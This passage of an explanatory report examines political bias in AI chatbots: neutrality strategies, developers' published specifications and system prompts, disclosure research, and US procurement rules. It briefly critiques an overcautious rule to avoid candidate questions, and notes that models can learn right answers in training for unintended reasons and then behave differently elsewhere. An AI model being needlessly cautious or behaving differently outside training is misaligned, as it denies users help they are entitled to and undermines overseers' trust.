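| Voting: direct answer | 88.6% | 93.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Human rights: direct answer | 64.6% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 64.6% |
| Disputed topics: several viewpoints | 99.3% | 98.0% | 69.1% | 91.9% |
| Disputed topics: took a side | 0.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 8.1% |

Two people checked 15 answers for each type of question and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75% of the time on average. Agreement was 93% for voting and 84% for disputed topics, but only 50% for human rights. The large differences between models on human rights may therefore be due in large part to how GPT-4o labelled the answers.

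The label for several viewpoints is also easy to earn. GPT-4o's 99.3% shows that it nearly always mentioned more than one view, but not that it treated those views equally well. In *Clash of Languages*, a grader compared pairs of answers, one for and one against the same position, and judged 14.5% of the pairs not to be even-handed.

### Four questions

Fisher and colleagues suggest choosing a technique with a decision tree, based on whether the user wants information or an opinion, whether the facts or the values are in dispute, and whether a balanced overview is feasible. The best choice depends on the subject.

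The question "Where can I register to vote?" needs a direct and correct answer. Refusing or changing the subject could keep someone from voting, and a range of chatbots that name different offices would be worse than useless. Users in conservative and liberal areas should get equally good help, even though the address and deadline will differ. Patten gives a comparable example from government. A fire service can protect a synagogue without favouring Judaism, because it offers everyone the same protection.

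A user might ask a chatbot which candidate to choose. The decision tree recommends avoiding a similar question, who is the best president, because a model cannot feasibly give a balanced overview. That seems too cautious for an election with a known list of candidates. A chatbot could ask what matters to the voter and then report where each candidate stands on those issues. It could use the same method for every user, even though the answers would differ. It would be much more worrying if the chatbot guessed a user's party from earlier conversations and recommended that party's candidate. That would be reflective neutrality, and it could strengthen a preference the user had never stated or examined.

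Reasonable pluralism seems the best approach to the question of whether abortion should be legal, as it does for gun control in Fisher and colleagues' example. A good answer would explain the moral status that different people give to a fetus, the claims they make about a woman's control of her body, and why many people would allow abortion in some circumstances but not others. Supporters of each view should recognise it as their own. Refusing to answer would be even-handed but would not inform the reader, and a chatbot that mirrored each user's views would tell both sides they were right.

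Fisher and colleagues say that the question "Do humans cause climate change?" is hard for a fixed decision tree because people interpret the tree's questions differently. A question about whether the facts are in dispute could refer to disagreement among scientists or among the public. If public disagreement counts, the tree leads towards a survey of viewpoints. But the evidence that human activity is the main cause of recent warming is overwhelming, and a chatbot that gave the opposite view equal standing would mislead its users. It should answer yes and explain how scientists know.

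### When accuracy and balance conflict

The climate question shows why public opinion is a poor guide to how certain a model should be. Rystrøm (2023), in *Apolitical Intelligence?*, tested Delphi, an early model for moral judgments, on the idea that a neutral model should be less certain when the public is more divided. For a yes-or-no question, the division can be measured as

4g(1 − g),

where g is the share of people who say yes. The result is 1 when opinion splits evenly and 0.36 when it splits 90 to 10. Delphi's uncertainty had no relation to this number. Its answers were also closer to the opinions of Democrats than to those of the population as a whole, and further from the opinions of Republicans.

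Delphi is now of historical interest, but the test has a general problem. It makes some sense for abortion, where a confident verdict would hide a deep disagreement about values. But if the test were applied to the causes of climate change, a model would have to become less certain whenever a misinformation campaign succeeded.

Accuracy can also produce unequal results for two parties. Suppose each party makes ten factual claims, of which eight are true for one party and five for the other. An accurate fact-checker will reject two claims from the first party and five from the second. To reject equal numbers, it would have to accept three of the second party's false claims, reject three of the first party's true ones, or do some of both. This is the conflict over base rates again. Fisher and colleagues similarly warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints,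 so a model might have to include worse information to look neutral.

For factual claims, even-handedness should mean applying the same standard of evidence to each side, however many of each side's claims turn out to be false. A tester could attribute the same claim first to one party and then to the other, and see whether the model's verdict changes. Patten's account allows for this standard because it treats neutrality as an important consideration that others can outweigh.

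Accuracy does not justify every slant, however. Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) found a left-wing lean in reward models meant to favour truth, the finding covered in the MIT News report. The lean has at least two possible explanations. The true statements in the training data may have fitted better with left-wing positions, so that removing the lean might reduce accuracy. Or the models may have picked up some other feature of the data that happened to go with left-wing views, which a developer could correct without losing accuracy. Under either explanation, a concern for truth could not justify a preference about whether abortion should be legal.

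An answer that contains only true statements can still be slanted if it leaves out facts that one side relies on. A chatbot asked about a carbon tax should say plainly that humans are warming the climate. It should then give the best evidence on what the tax would cost, who would pay and how far it would cut emissions, including findings that each side would rather not discuss.

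## The difference between eliminating bias and making the attempt visible

Even a developer with a sensible policy for every kind of political question will release a model that sometimes departs from it. People who object to this may want the developer to eliminate bias, reduce it, or publish an account of what it tried and what is still wrong. A developer can meet any one of these demands without meeting the other two.

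### Three demands and four developers

Let b₀ be the size of a bias before a developer tries to correct it, and b₁ its size afterwards on the same measure.

- *No residual bias* means that b₁ = 0.
- *Lower residual bias* means that b₁ < b₀.
- *A visible attempt* means that the developer publishes what it did and its best estimate of b₁, however large that is.

A model that never had the bias satisfies b₁ = 0 even if its developer reduced nothing and kept no record. A developer can also halve a bias without telling anyone, or publish an excellent account of an attempt that had no effect.

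Four hypothetical developers each start with a chatbot that adds caveats to 60% of its essays for one party's health plan and 30% of its essays for the other's. All four agree that this gap of 30 percentage points should be zero. Two of them cut it to 10 points, and two fail to change it. In each pair, one developer publishes a record of its attempt and the other doesn't.

| Gap before and after | Public record | No residual bias | Lower residual bias | Visible attempt |
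|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, then 10 points | Yes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 30, then 10 points | No | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 30, then 30 points | Yes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 30, then 30 points | No | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Someone who demands zero bias must reject all four chatbots and give no credit for cutting the gap by two thirds. No developer could prove that its chatbot had reached exactly zero, either. With 1,000 essays for each party, sampling error alone makes the measured gap uncertain by about 4 points in either direction.

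The demand for lower bias separates good results from bad ones, but whether a developer meets it depends on its starting point. A company that cuts a gap from 60 points to 40 meets it, while a company whose gap was always 5 points does not. Secrecy also makes the demand hard to enforce. If a secretive developer cuts a gap from 30 points to 10, outsiders can test the chatbot and find the remaining 10 points, but they can't confirm the original 30 or tell whether the developer regards that gap of 10 as a fault or as justified.

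A developer can meet the demand for a visible attempt without reducing bias at all. An honest record of a failed attempt has some value, because users learn which way the chatbot leans and other developers learn which method to avoid. But a company that made one half-hearted attempt and described it accurately would also meet the demand.

### What the record should contain

To judge an attempt, an outsider needs to know what the developer was aiming for, what it did and how far the model still falls short. That takes six kinds of information:

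- a definition of the bias, precise enough for two readers to agree on whether an answer shows it;
- a behaviour specification, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers;
- the system prompt;
- the training aims, meaning the qualities that the developer rewarded;
- test results, including known failures;
- a dated record of changes to any of these.

Companies may also disclose several of these documents under Executive Order 14319, which covers US government purchases of language models.

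A good definition of bias lets critics see which standard a developer is using and dispute it. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) divides political bias into five kinds: dismissing the user's view (for example, by putting the user's words in scare quotes), amplifying the user's slant, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively when nobody asked for a one-sided answer, and refusing a political request without good reason. If an angry user complains about immigration and the chatbot's reply echoes that anger, the reply is biased by OpenAI's definition. A supporter of reflective neutrality, which matches each user's own leaning, could call the same reply neutral. Without a published definition, readers can't tell which of these standards a developer means by "unbiased".

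In the same document, OpenAI discloses that its models showed moderate bias when questions were emotionally charged, and that strongly worded liberal questions affected them more than strongly worded conservative ones. A user who knows this can rephrase an angry question before relying on the answer.

### OpenAI's rules on objectivity

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out how the models behind ChatGPT should behave. The October 2025 version forbids the assistant from steering users towards an agenda of its own, whether by omitting viewpoints or by refusing to discuss controversial subjects.

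OpenAI's rules on objectivity vary with the question. If a user asks whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should rely on the best scientific evidence. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. But it should clearly condemn slavery and genocide. OpenAI concedes that this policy may be controversial, because the assistant may stay neutral on matters that some people consider morally wrong.

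Where several views exist, the assistant should present the strongest arguments for each and give each attention according to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. These criteria can conflict, since a popular view may have little evidence behind it. OpenAI favours the evidence on purely factual questions, but many policy questions mix facts with values. The wording leaves the model considerable discretion on those questions, and a critic can point to the exact sentence and propose a better one.

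The *Model Spec* also addresses a stereotype. In one example, a user wants to know what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, and an answer that refers to the nurse as "her" breaks a rule against unnecessary assumptions. OpenAI's chosen target is thus to use neither "she" nor "he" for a nurse whose sex is unknown.

These rules are defaults, and a business that builds on OpenAI's models can override the one on objectivity. For instance, the business can tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. But in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The public rules are therefore a better guide to ChatGPT than to another company's chatbot built on the same model.

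Specifications are also a target that models do not fully meet. OpenAI usually writes its specification to describe behaviour it expects from its models within about three months. It says models can depart from the specification because training lags behind a new rule, accidentally teaches something inconsistent with the rules, or misses unusual situations. A model can also learn to give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. The company has published a set of tests to track these departures. Without such tests, a specification is only weak evidence of how a model behaves, though it is good evidence of what the developer wants.

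OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain dated summaries of updates to the specification in September, October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for loaded political questions. The summaries of the last two updates mention no change to the rules on objectivity, but both refer to minor edits without listing them, so readers have to compare the full texts to be certain that those rules stayed the same.

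### Anthropic's traits and system prompt

Anthropic publishes the system prompt of its Claude chatbot and seven examples of the character traits it has rewarded in training since early 2024. According to these traits, Claude should not be identifiable as conservative or liberal, should avoid strong partisan stances on complex issues, and should discuss abortion, gun control and immigration without offering personal opinions. It should also respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views, and inform people without pushing them to question their own perspectives.

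A reasonable person could dispute each of these choices. A teacher might want a chatbot to challenge students' assumptions. A progressive might ask why Claude should respect traditional institutions rather than just describe them accurately, and a conservative might ask the same about progressive views.

The system prompt tells Claude to follow a list of ideal behaviours. These include describing each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support, a standard known as the Ideological Turing Test, and making the best case for "most viewpoints" on request. The word "most" does not specify which viewpoints Anthropic excludes.

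Publication also lets outsiders compare one document with another. One of the traits is that Claude does not produce rhetoric that could be used in political advertisements. But Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which requests for campaign content count as legitimate and Claude should help. Anthropic may have revised the trait, since it calls the list experimental and changes it regularly, or it may distinguish campaign content from advertising. A voter or a campaign manager can ask which explanation is right only because both texts are public.

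The published traits do not show how strongly each one affected Claude, since a trait rewarded in training could barely change a model's answers. To measure a trait's effect, outsiders would need results from otherwise identical models trained with and without it. It would be useful for any developer to publish such results.

Small corrections belong in the record too. Eleven days after publishing its test of political bias, Anthropic added a dated note correcting the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers that acknowledged opposing views from 28% to 35%. Anyone who had quoted the old figure could learn from the note that it was wrong.

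### Labels for answers and for whole systems

Fisher and colleagues define two ways to disclose a bias that remains. *Output transparency* attaches a description of the bias to each answer:

M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)},

where yᵢ is an answer with bias i, and b(i) describes that bias. *System transparency* attaches a description B(i) to the whole model Mᵢ. Neither definition limits the bias itself. Even an openly partisan chatbot would qualify. Fisher and colleagues accordingly rate both techniques as good for usefulness, clarity and users' control, but poor for safety and fairness.

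Labels on single answers range from a general warning that the model makes mistakes to a statement that an answer leans left. The general warning is almost useless for making bias visible, because it gives neither the direction nor the size of the bias. A more specific label requires someone to detect the bias first. A model could examine its own answer, but Fisher and colleagues warn that self-analysis might amplify the bias. They also found no classifier designed specifically for political bias.

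Their small experiment suggests that models label partial answers most readily when users have stated a viewpoint and so need the label least. DeepSeek R1 labelled its answer as partial 98% of the time when the prompt included a left- or right-leaning viewpoint. On the same disputed topics without a stated viewpoint, it took a side without a label in 20.8% of its answers and added a label in only 1.3%. GPT-4o classified the answers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the contrast is large.

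Fisher and colleagues suggest a *political nutrition label* for whole systems, modelled on the labels on packaged food. It would place a model on several scales, such as economic ideology, social ideology and attitude to the establishment, and describe the training data and the make-up of the teams that developed and tested the model. Because biases vary from place to place, each country and language would have its own label.

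The comparison with food labels is helpful up to a point. Several numbers are better than a single verdict of "biased" or "unbiased", and shoppers can choose the product with less salt without understanding chemistry. But a laboratory can measure salt without deciding what amount is fair, whereas a model's position on a left-to-right scale depends on which questions the tester asked and where the tester put the centre. A useful label would have to name the test, the date and the version of the system prompt, since a company can change the prompt overnight. A business that gives the model its own political instructions would need a new label.

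Someone must also choose the scales, and Fisher and colleagues recognise that this is a political decision. A government could make labels compulsory, as the United States does for food, but a ruling party might demand a score for how well each model supports the current leader. Independent organisations would be harder for a government to capture, but they have less money and usually depend on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

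### What outsiders gain from seeing the attempt

Journalists had a similar argument before language models existed. David Weinberger, who writes about the internet and knowledge, defended the slogan in the title of his 2009 Joho the Blog post, *Transparency is the new objectivity*. At the 2004 Democratic convention, he had asked the reporter Walter Mears which candidate he supported. Mears replied that readers could not trust his writing if he told them, and Weinberger answered that they needed to know his preference in order to trust it.

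Weinberger reasoned that every writer has a point of view, so claiming objectivity only hides it. Readers who can see a writer's sources and values can correct for some of the writer's bias. Links make this practical on the web because readers can follow a claim to its source, whereas looking up a footnote in a printed newspaper takes time and often fails.

The argument only partly applies to chatbots. A behaviour specification discloses the values a developer wanted, but it doesn't show which of the billions of sentences in the training text led to a particular answer. Newspaper readers all see the same article and can point out its faults to one another, but most chatbot conversations are private. Someone who sees only one answer may miss a slant that would be obvious across a thousand.

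How well users can correct for a bias depends on what kind it is. If a chatbot's estimates of the cost of health plans are on average 2 billion dollars too low, a user who knows this can add 2 billion to the next estimate. This removes the bias, though not the random error. Users can't make a similar correction to an essay that leaves out the best argument for one side, because they would need to know the argument to add it. For political slant, the practical remedy is for users to ask for the opposing case or consult another source, which a disclosure can only prompt them to do.

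Making the attempt visible helps critics more reliably than it helps individual users. OpenAI argues that a public target lets people tell whether some behaviour is a mistake or a deliberate choice. If ChatGPT takes sides on euthanasia, it is breaking OpenAI's rule, and the remedy is better training. A critic who objects when it declines to take sides has to challenge the rule itself. Such criticism sometimes has an effect, and OpenAI credits public input for several changes in the September 2025 update.

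None of this requires giving up on objectivity. Nieman Lab's *On transparency, objectivity, and the near occasion of subjectivity* (2009) broadly supported Weinberger's slogan but asked why journalists couldn't aim for both transparency and objectivity. Developers can also aim for both, as OpenAI and Anthropic attempt to do by publishing their rules on objectivity.

### When a warning does not protect people

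Disclosure can also make matters worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the volunteers' estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose that incentive, they gave more inflated advice than when they could keep it secret. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates ended up less accurate.

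Cain and his co-authors suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects people to discount the advice may exaggerate to compensate, and one who has given a fair warning may feel freer to mislead. A language model presumably does neither just because a label appears beside its answer, but a company might. Once it has disclosed a left-wing slant on a label, its managers may feel less pressure to pay for removing the slant. The finding about the volunteers applies more directly, since chatbot users must also decide how much to discount the answers they get.

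Evidence on language models is thinner. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked to a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo secretly instructed to be liberal, conservative or neutral. Participants gave their opinions on obscure subjects, such as a wildlife law from 1900, before and after talking to the model. They also played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services.

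The slanted models swayed people even against their own party's position. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model gave education 5.0 points more and public safety 6.6 points less. The conversations were short, and participants sent an average of five messages.

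Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the model had been biased. Only 54% of those who had talked to a slanted model recognised that it was. Recognising the bias made no statistically significant difference to its influence in either task. Fisher and colleagues later cited the experiment as a reason to think that transparency does not remove the harm.

That is a reasonable worry, but the experiment did not test disclosure. Nobody told the participants about the bias before or during the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign who would notice it, so those who did may have differed from the others in ways that mattered. Perhaps they had received the most blatant answers, which could have been more or less persuasive. Because the question came at the end, some people may have recognised the bias only after making their decisions.

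The experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two groups, a researcher needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes. The published margin of error for the Democrats' cut to education implies a σ of about 12 points. If a warning halved the cut of 5.7 points, δ would be 2.85 and n about 280. In the whole experiment, only 101 people noticed the bias, and they were spread over two parties and two slanted models.

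People who rated their knowledge of AI as above average seemed slightly less susceptible in some comparisons. This was also a correlation, and the paper treats it as a hypothesis for further work.

A proper test would randomly assign people to receive no warning, a general warning that the model may be biased, or a specific one, such as "this model favours spending on public safety". Another group might see the opposing case alongside the model's advice. If the specific warning worked much better than the general one, developers would have good reason to publish the direction and size of each known bias. If only the opposing case worked, a warning would be a poor substitute for a balanced answer.

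### True statements that mislead

A developer can also choose what to disclose. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that someone can explain an unfair system with simple rules that match most of its decisions but look much fairer.

For example, suppose an insurer's system rejects 150 of 500 applicants in Group A (30%) and 100 of 500 in Group B (20%). The insurer publishes a simple rule to explain the system. The rule matches 950 of the 1,000 decisions, and the other 50 are all people in Group A whom the system rejected but the rule would accept. Under the rule, both groups have a rejection rate of 20%. The insurer could truthfully advertise an explanation that is 95% accurate and shows no gap between the groups, even though the system's rejection rates differ by 10 percentage points.

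A behaviour specification could mislead in the same way if it described most of a model's answers correctly but the exceptions all disadvantaged one party. Readers can guard against this by testing the model instead of relying on its description.

Developers may also publish test results selectively. If a biased model has a 20% chance of passing any one test by luck, and the developer runs ten independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A developer that published only the tests its model passed would be reporting a true but nearly worthless result. Developers can avoid this problem by announcing the tests in advance and reporting all of them.

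OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Most of the answers in that denominator aren't about politics, so readers could learn little about ChatGPT's political answers from this figure alone. OpenAI published it alongside its finding of moderate bias on charged questions, and the two results together give readers a much better picture than either would alone.

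Outside access makes selective disclosure harder. Anthropic has released its test questions and the instructions for its grader model, so other people can rerun the test or show that it omits something important. By April 2026, Anthropic was also working with three outside organisations on a wider review of how its models handle free expression and political conversations. Such a review is most informative if the reviewers can choose their own questions and publish unfavourable findings.

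### Who sees the record and who bears the bias

Disclosing a bias helps most when the people it affects can see the disclosure, understand it and act on it. A voter who reads that a chatbot tends to leave out conservative arguments on taxation can ask for them or use a different chatbot. A newspaper can test the claim and press the developer to fix the problem. But many users will never read the disclosure, and those who do may not adjust enough for the bias, so the developer should still reduce it where possible and disclose what remains.

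Job applicants are in a much weaker position. The employer chooses the model and may receive its documentation, while the applicant often doesn't know which model screened the CV, or that any model did. An applicant who is denied an interview because of a gap like those Karvonen and Marks found cannot ask the model for a second opinion or correct the score. Publishing the gap could help that applicant only if it led the employer or the developer to close it.

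## What laws and official standards require of developers

Few rules on AI bias limit the bias itself, although a law can force an employer or developer to correct a bias they might otherwise only disclose. Most rules require developers to look for bias, take reasonable steps against it and document the work. The US government's rules on political slant use stronger language about neutrality, but in practice they also rely mainly on documentation.

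### What Executive Order 14319 forbids

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025. It applies only to language models that federal agencies buy, so a company that sells only to the public does not have to follow it.

Agencies may buy only models developed according to two principles. The first, *truth-seeking*, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, *ideological neutrality*, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

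Taken alone, that is a demand for no political bias. But the next sentence, which sets out what developers must not do, is much narrower. A developer breaks it only if all of these are true:

- the model's output contains a partisan or ideological judgment;
- the developer put the judgment there intentionally;
- the user did not prompt it;
- it is not "otherwise readily accessible" to the user.

A chatbot might add caveats to essays for one party's health plan twice as often as to essays for the other's. The developer has not broken this rule if the gap came from the training text and nobody intended it. It has broken the rule if it secretly told the chatbot to cast doubt on the first plan, but probably not if the same instruction was in a published system prompt, where users could look it up. The rule is therefore aimed at slant that is both deliberate and hidden. The study of training data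 by Ceron and colleagues suggests that much of the slant in real models is not deliberate.

The rule is less clear for a developer that discovers an accidental slant and releases the chatbot anyway, because the order doesn't define "intentionally". To "encode" a judgment most naturally means to put it in, but an agency could argue that knowingly leaving a slant in place makes it intentional. On that reading, a developer that never tests its model would face less legal risk than one that does, unless publishing the test results counts as compliance.

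The order required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, to let vendors meet the duty of transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. OMB also had to allow for technical limitations and, where practicable, avoid making vendors reveal a model's weights. If a vendor breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

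The order is also not neutral between ideologies, as Humphreys complained. It counts the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. If a civil servant asks a model to summarise the research on prejudice against African American English, truth-seeking requires an accurate summary, but an official who dislikes the research could call that summary ideological. The order's list also includes discrimination by race or sex, so, read literally, it covers some group disparities, whichever group they favour, as well as political slant.

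### Two levels of disclosure

In December 2025, OMB director Russell Vought gave agencies detailed instructions in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). He repeated the two principles but left out the words "such as DEI".

Whenever an agency buys a language model, it must request a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model or its data (usually called a model card, system card or data card), guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. None of these has to include a measurement of political slant. The memo says that cards often include test scores, but it doesn't specify which tests.

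An agency that needs more assurance can request a second set of documents. These may cover the system prompt, the content filters, changes a reseller has made to the model, and the methods and results of any bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics. According to the memo, agencies may want these documents for chatbots that the public will use, while truthfulness is likely to matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

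That flexibility is sensible, but the memo sets no numerical threshold for either principle. A vendor whose chatbot has a gap of 30 percentage points in its caveats could submit the same kinds of document as a vendor whose chatbot has a gap of 1 point. Each agency would have to decide for itself whether the larger gap is acceptable, and two agencies could reach opposite decisions about the same model.

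The memo directs agencies to make the disclosure requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that tries to correct a slant but only partly succeeds is therefore in a much better position than one that refuses. The memo mainly requires vendors to make a visible attempt to reduce bias, and it also requires less bias once an agency has identified a problem.

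The law firm Crowell & Moring reads the memo in much the same way in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), noting that it does not forbid the purchase of any particular model and that many developers already publish at least some of the required information. But the firm warns that vendors who fail to meet a condition of payment could face liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that obtain federal money by deception. That gives vendors a reason to report their test results accurately and not to promise perfect neutrality.

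The memo does not apply to national security systems, models an agency obtains under a free open-source licence, or AI a contractor happens to use for its own administration. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it, but the executive order has no expiry date.

### How agencies turned the principles into contract terms

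Agencies needed contract wording, and they chose very different versions. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers that has the same title as the memo, contains a complete clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a final version in the autumn.

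| Text | Main duty concerning neutrality | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | Developers must not intentionally encode ideological judgments | Judgments that the user prompted or can readily see |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Contractors must make "commercial efforts" to follow the same ban | None |
| Energy Department clause, May 2026 | The model must not systematically favour any party or viewpoint by default | Perspectives that the user requests |
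| Final GSA clause, October 2026 | Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | None stated |

The Energy Department's clause is the strictest because it applies to what the model does, whatever the developer intended. A slant that came entirely from the training text would violate it. The contractor must run documented tests for ideological and demographic bias, correct at no extra cost any material bias that the government identifies, and verify every year that the model still complies. If the contractor fails to correct a violation in time, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

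The clause comes close to demanding no residual bias, although the word "systematically" allows occasional lapses. It sets no figure for how large or frequent a slant must be to count as systematic. Taken literally, its protection of "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" also conflicts with its own requirement of truthfulness, because a model that says humans are warming the climate puts the opposite view at a disadvantage. To make sense of the clause, a contracting officer would have to read it as requiring the same standard of evidence for every side. The letter does not yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of its national laboratories.

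The GSA draft dropped the order's exception for judgments that users request or can see, so a contractor could breach the draft's terms by giving its model a political instruction, even if it had published that instruction in full. The draft also let the government test a model at any time with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. Secret benchmarks are harder to train for, but a contractor that fails can't tell whether the test was fair.

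GSA revised the draft in June, but contractors still objected. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade group, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, as saying that many contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, a software company that offers other developers' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. These objections are strong against a guarantee of results but weaker against a duty to test, because a reseller can run paired prompts without access to a model's weights.

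GSA's final AI contract clause took effect on 19 October. It covers chatbots, agents and document tools with a built-in language model, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final version dropped most references to the "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. GSA kept the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can now suspend a model at any time. If an agency ends an order because of a contractor's failure, the contractor pays removal costs only up to 25% of the order's value.

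One of the surviving terms requires a contractor to tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases the bias in a model's output. The contractor can do this reliably only if it measures the bias before and after the change. The term makes it harder for bias to increase unnoticed, but it doesn't require the original bias to be small.

Reactions to the final clause were mostly favourable, with reservations. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the response of Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, who considered the original requirement technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could apply the label to whatever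 they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause gave officials less opportunity to put political pressure on vendors, though still some.

A Defense Department strategy from January 2026 ordered officials to produce benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and to make objectivity a primary criterion for buying AI. R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called that deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem, and the legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* objects that the strategy did not define the criterion. In October the department issued contract templates. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that each part of the department must follow the White House's directives but may adapt the wording to the risk of a particular purchase.

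### Enforcement against vendors

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, responds that the administration had not imposed any by March 2026. Hickok's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. A coalition that included Hickok's own organisation had told OMB that Grok repeated conspiracy theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust deniers' talking points, but the government went on expanding its use of the chatbot.

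The case also shows that a developer can meet the minimum level of disclosure while revealing little. According to Hickok, xAI's card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about what the company was doing to reduce it, and an updated card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Because M-26-04 doesn't specify what a card must cover, an agency could accept either one. The memo also didn't immediately affect xAI's 18-month contract from September 2025. Agencies have to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them.

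Hickok wants independent testing and the suspension of any contract whose vendor cannot provide a neutral and unbiased model. Independent testing would correct a weakness in M-26-04, which lets vendors report their own test results. The suspension proposal is hard to reconcile with Hickok's statement in the same article that bias is inherent in the data and design of all AI systems. If that is true, and "unbiased" means free of all bias, the government would have to suspend every contract. A workable rule would need to limit how much bias is acceptable.

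In 2026 the government stopped using Anthropic's models after a dispute with the Defense Department over how the military could use them, a very public split according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In August a federal judge ruled that the government's actions were unlawful, including the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The dispute was not about political slant, so the case gives little indication of how a court would treat a termination on that ground. But it shows that a vendor can challenge the government's reasons, and an agency with no agreed measure of neutrality would find its reasons hard to defend.

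### Standards that expect some bias to remain

In 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Special Publication 1270, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reva Schwartz and colleagues. It states that an AI system cannot have zero risk of bias, and recommends identifying, measuring, managing and reducing bias rather than trying to eliminate it.

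NIST's reason is that bias comes from three kinds of source. *Systemic* bias comes from institutions, such as a hospital that has long served some neighbourhoods badly. *Statistical and computational* bias comes from unrepresentative data or a badly chosen method. *Human* bias comes from the people who design a system or interpret its output. Even if a developer corrected the data perfectly, the system could still be biased because nurses trust its advice more for some patients than for others.

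A claim about zero risk is weaker than the claim that every system is biased. It matches the more defensible version of Resnik's argument, that nobody can be sure a repair is complete. NIST's publication is guidance, so nobody breaks the law by ignoring it.

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination. High-risk systems include software for screening job applicants and for deciding who qualifies for public benefits. Providers must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

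These rules require providers to reduce bias but don't specify how much may remain. What counts as "appropriate" is open to argument, but a provider that found a serious bias and did nothing would clearly fail to comply. Article 10 also permits providers to process sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, an insurer could not check whether its model wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than another.

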